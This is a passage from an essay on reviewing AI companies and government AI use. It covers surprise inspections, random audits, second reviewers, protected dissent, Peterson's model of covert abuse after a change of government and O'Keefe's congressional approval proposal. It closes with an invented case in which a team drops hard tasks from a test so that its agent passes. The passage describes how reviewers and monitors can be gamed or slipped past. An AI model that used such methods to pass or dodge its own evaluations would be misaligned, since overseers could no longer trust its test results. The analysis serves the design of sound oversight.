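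This kind of access is expensive. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days on site but needed six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Evaluators who stay for years may also grow close to the staff they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at the company, although few people have the necessary skills, and evaluators who rotate out take their knowledge of the company's systems with them.

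### Checking without warning

Inspectors find more violations when restaurants have less warning. Hotels and casinos in Las Vegas often contain several restaurants, and an inspector may visit more than one on the same trip. The first gets little notice, but the others can see the inspector coming. *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) found that inspectors cited restaurants for 31% more critical violations when they came first than when the same restaurants came later. In Los Angeles, *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance* (Makofske, 2019) found 16% more major violations when a restaurant was the only one inspected at its site that day.

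These differences show how much a kitchen can tidy up at short notice. They are weaker evidence about problems that take months to fix or hide, and Charnock and colleagues accept that surprise adds little where a company couldn't easily manipulate the result even with notice. Surprise visits to an AI company could also be disruptive, because evaluators need security clearance and supervision, and the company might have to pause a training run.

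Choosing at random whom to check is a separate decision from making the timing a surprise, and its record is less encouraging. In another experiment in India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. But its information was still poor, so there is reason to keep some random checks for problems it doesn't suspect.

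Random checks are good at finding common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether a company's staff still understand its research as AI does more of it. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, the chance is 29% if only one piece in 50 would fail, so a reviewer worried about a single dangerous model needs to examine that model.

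Tests can be unpredictable too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies promise not to keep auditors' test questions or train models on them, and that auditors plant marked data to detect whether a company has broken that promise. It also recommends giving companies a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor reaches a final conclusion, since outsiders can't easily check a secret test for mistakes.

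### Separate reviewers and protected dissent

In the earlier example, an agency that only predicts what the president's office will approve gets 20 of every 100 flawed drafts through. If a health reviewer who independently misses 20% of flawed drafts must also approve them, the agency can get only 4 through, even if it predicts both reviewers perfectly. The second reviewer restores the protection that was lost when the agency stopped judging drafts itself, even though neither reviewer refuses anything.

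Adding a second reviewer works only if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same flaws. A second reviewer also stops some sound drafts, and two reviewers with incompatible demands can block every draft. If the law required the health reviewer to reject any limit above 15 while the office refused anything below 20, no new limit could pass, and people would go on drinking water at 50.

Protected dissent is meant to preserve the agency's own judgement instead. A toxicologist who thinks 20 is too weak could tell the reviewer so in writing without risking their job. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators interview a company's staff directly and protecting whistleblowers from both the company and the evaluators' own employer. They warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and it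 is hard to write a rule that protects those secrets without silencing warnings.

How an organization collects dissent also matters. Anthropic's follow-up with the five employees who gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6 would be less of a problem if a reviewer had received their original answers first.

### Explaining approvals

OIRA must explain in writing why it returns a rule, but it can clear one without giving reasons. If it also had to write down what persuaded it to clear a rule and what would have changed its mind, casual approval would be harder. Other agencies could copy good work instead of guessing at the reviewer's tastes, and critics could challenge OIRA's reasoning.

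Writing full explanations would take considerable staff time in an office that reviews hundreds of rules a year, so OIRA might write them only for the most important rules and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers under pressure may also repeat stock phrases. A deeper problem is that the next proposer can learn from a good explanation exactly what will pass review.

### Clear standards and the officials who inherit them

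*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of that difficulty. Governments that want AI to help make administrative decisions need standard criteria, repeatable checks and good records to defend those decisions in court. These also make violations easier to detect. But a later government that wants to abuse its power can study the same criteria, submit variations until one passes, and keep the appearance of legality. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what triggers scrutiny the "alignment surface", which doesn't refer to aligning AI with human values.

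The model has three stages. First, laws and long-term investment set the safeguards. Second, institutions under pressure to modernise choose how much of their work to put through AI-assisted review (*x*) and how far to standardise it (*s*). Wider use requires more standardisation because staff can't examine every uncertain case by hand. Third, a new executive inherits the system and, with some probability, is an autocrat.

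An autocrat can succeed through open abuse, which standardised records make harder, or through covert abuse that passes review. The chance that covert abuse succeeds is 1 − e^(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*₀ + *ηxs*. *μ*₀ is the vulnerability without a standardised system, and stronger safeguards reduce *η*. The term *xs* multiplies scale by standardisation because wider use gives the autocrat more places to try, and standardisation lets the autocrat reuse a trick that worked.

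One result is a threshold. For any level of risk that a country considers tolerable, there is a scale of use beyond which covert abuse exceeds it. Another is that standardisation can go from helpful to harmful. For example, suppose open abuse succeeds with probability ½(1 − *s*)², and *μ* = *s*/2. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model's assumptions:

| Standardisation, *s* | Open abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
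|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 24% | 32% |
| 1 | 0% | 39% | 39% |

Total risk is lowest at a standardisation level of about 0.55. The first increases in standardisation prevent most blatant abuse. Further increases prevent little more, but they keep making covert abuse easier. If the government used the system half as widely, the best level would rise to about 0.76.

The model's last main result is that the danger can remain after its cause is gone. A budget crisis may push a government past the threshold, and later democratic governments may repair only part of the system because rebuilding it completely would be too expensive.

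Peterson's model separates auditability, which helps overseers, from a standard boundary, which helps insiders, so Peterson doesn't conclude that governments should keep worse records. In the invented example, perfect records with the boundary still at 0.55 would eliminate open abuse and leave a total risk of 24%, lower than any row in the table. This result favours logging changes and publishing reasons, as long as officials can't use the review itself to find out what will pass.

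Limiting the number of attempts is one way to stop officials who keep varying a harmful proposal until it passes. If each variation has a 2% chance of passing and doing lasting damage, an official who can try 50 has a 64% chance of success, compared with 10% for one who can try five. It also helps to separate the people who evaluate proposals from those who carry them out, and to reverse abuses quickly. Limiting attempts conflicts with pre-filing review, because the repeated early comments that help an honest agency improve its draft also give a dishonest one more attempts.

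Standardisation need not do harm, because clearer rules may leave fewer ambiguous cases to exploit. Peterson accepts that if the number of such cases falls fast enough, the reversal disappears. The paper offers a theory whose predictions others could test. One is that after a change of government, contested actions will pass more often in agencies with widely used, standardised review. Vague standards also do harm, because they push developers to please officials, as the export order against Anthropic may have done.

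Restaurant owners know the hygiene code but not when the inspector will come. A reviewer of AI models could similarly publish the hazards it tests for and the level of risk it will accept, while keeping the test questions private and changing them regularly. Developers could then predict what they have to achieve without being able to rehearse the answers. Agencies that share review software would need to be especially careful, because a trick that gets past one copy may work on all of them.

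### Asking Congress to approve government AI

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, first published in Lawfare, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a new review that would depend heavily on anticipation. O'Keefe argues that civil servants and soldiers restrain a president partly because they can refuse unlawful orders. Obedient AI systems would remove that restraint, and Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice in their design. But Congress could judge a particular system, much as the Senate judges a nominee.

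Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would ban AI in these cases by default and penalise officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban. To use an AI system in one of them, the president would have to submit a technical description, test results, planned safeguards and rules on who could use the system and for what. Congress could amend the plan and would approve it by passing an ordinary law.

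O'Keefe expects the executive to develop and test systems "to maximize the likelihood that Congress signs off", and to ask committees which tests to run. This could work well because a refusal would leave the ban in place, which a cautious Congress can tolerate, so the executive would have to offer something Congress wants. Congress could also amend the text, not just accept or refuse it. Except for classified systems, published amendments and votes would leave a much better record than a telephone call to OIRA.

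But committees that choose the tests would partly be reviewing their own advice. O'Keefe wants a new congressional office with its own AI experts, divided into majority and minority staff. The minority staff could run tests that the executive hasn't seen, giving the review a second, less predictable judge. O'Keefe still expects the office to rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive.

Agencies would also shape their proposals to fit the exemptions. O'Keefe would approve narrow AI systems in advance, along with testing and development, so an agency could describe a broad system as several narrow ones or let a "test" run for years. O'Keefe recognises the danger of prolonged tests and thinks careful drafting can manage it. O'Keefe also recommends generous funding for prototypes, which would make a refusal look wasteful once the agencies had a finished system waiting.

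Timing is a bigger problem, because a president whose party controls Congress could win approval for a system with weak safeguards, and the next president would inherit it. This is the situation in Peterson's model. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for risky systems, which would help most if approval lapsed soon after each new president took office. Because approval is a law, the president could also veto a version with more safeguards than they wanted. The ban would then remain, but a Congress that wanted the system would have to anticipate the president's objections too.

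### An illustration: one release, reviewed twice

In this imaginary example, a company wants to release an AI agent that writes software. Its release committee won't approve an agent that breaks its instructions in more than 2% of test tasks. In the team's first test, the agent breaks them in 6%, mostly on tasks that take many hours. The team drops the long tasks from the test, and the rate falls to 1.5%. The team's leader phones the committee's secretary, who says that figure should be fine. An engineer who thinks the long tasks belong in the test tells only their manager.

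The committee receives a report with the 1.5% figure and approves the release. The alternative is a review that uses the measures above:

| | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| What the team files | The final test result and a safety case | Every test result, the release plan it would choose on its own, and the options it rejected |
| Who sees the file | The committee | The committee, a separate security reviewer and the board's safety committee |
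| What the log contains | One submission and one approval | The phone call, each change to the test and the reason for it |
| Who tests the model | The team | The team, then the committee's own staff with private questions |
| Where the engineer's objection goes | To the manager | Directly to the committee, in the engineer's own words |
| What the company publishes | That the model passed review | The committee's reasons, with sensitive details removed |

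Under the second review, the team knows from the start that dropping the long tasks won't help, because the 6% result will be in the file and the committee's staff will test long tasks themselves. The team considers limiting the agent to short tasks, but instead spends three weeks retraining it. The rate falls to 1.8% with the long tasks included. The security reviewer tests whether the company's controls would stop an agent that did break its instructions. The reviewer finds a gap, and the team closes it before the committee votes.

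The committee approves this release too, so the company's count of refusals is zero under both reviews. The better review takes three weeks and needs a testing staff. It also makes the team somewhat less candid, since its leader may hesitate to phone the secretary, and gives the team a reason not to run a test whose result it would rather not file. An auditor could compare the company's computing records with the file for a few randomly chosen days. This might reveal a test that the team ran and left out, but not one that it decided never to run.
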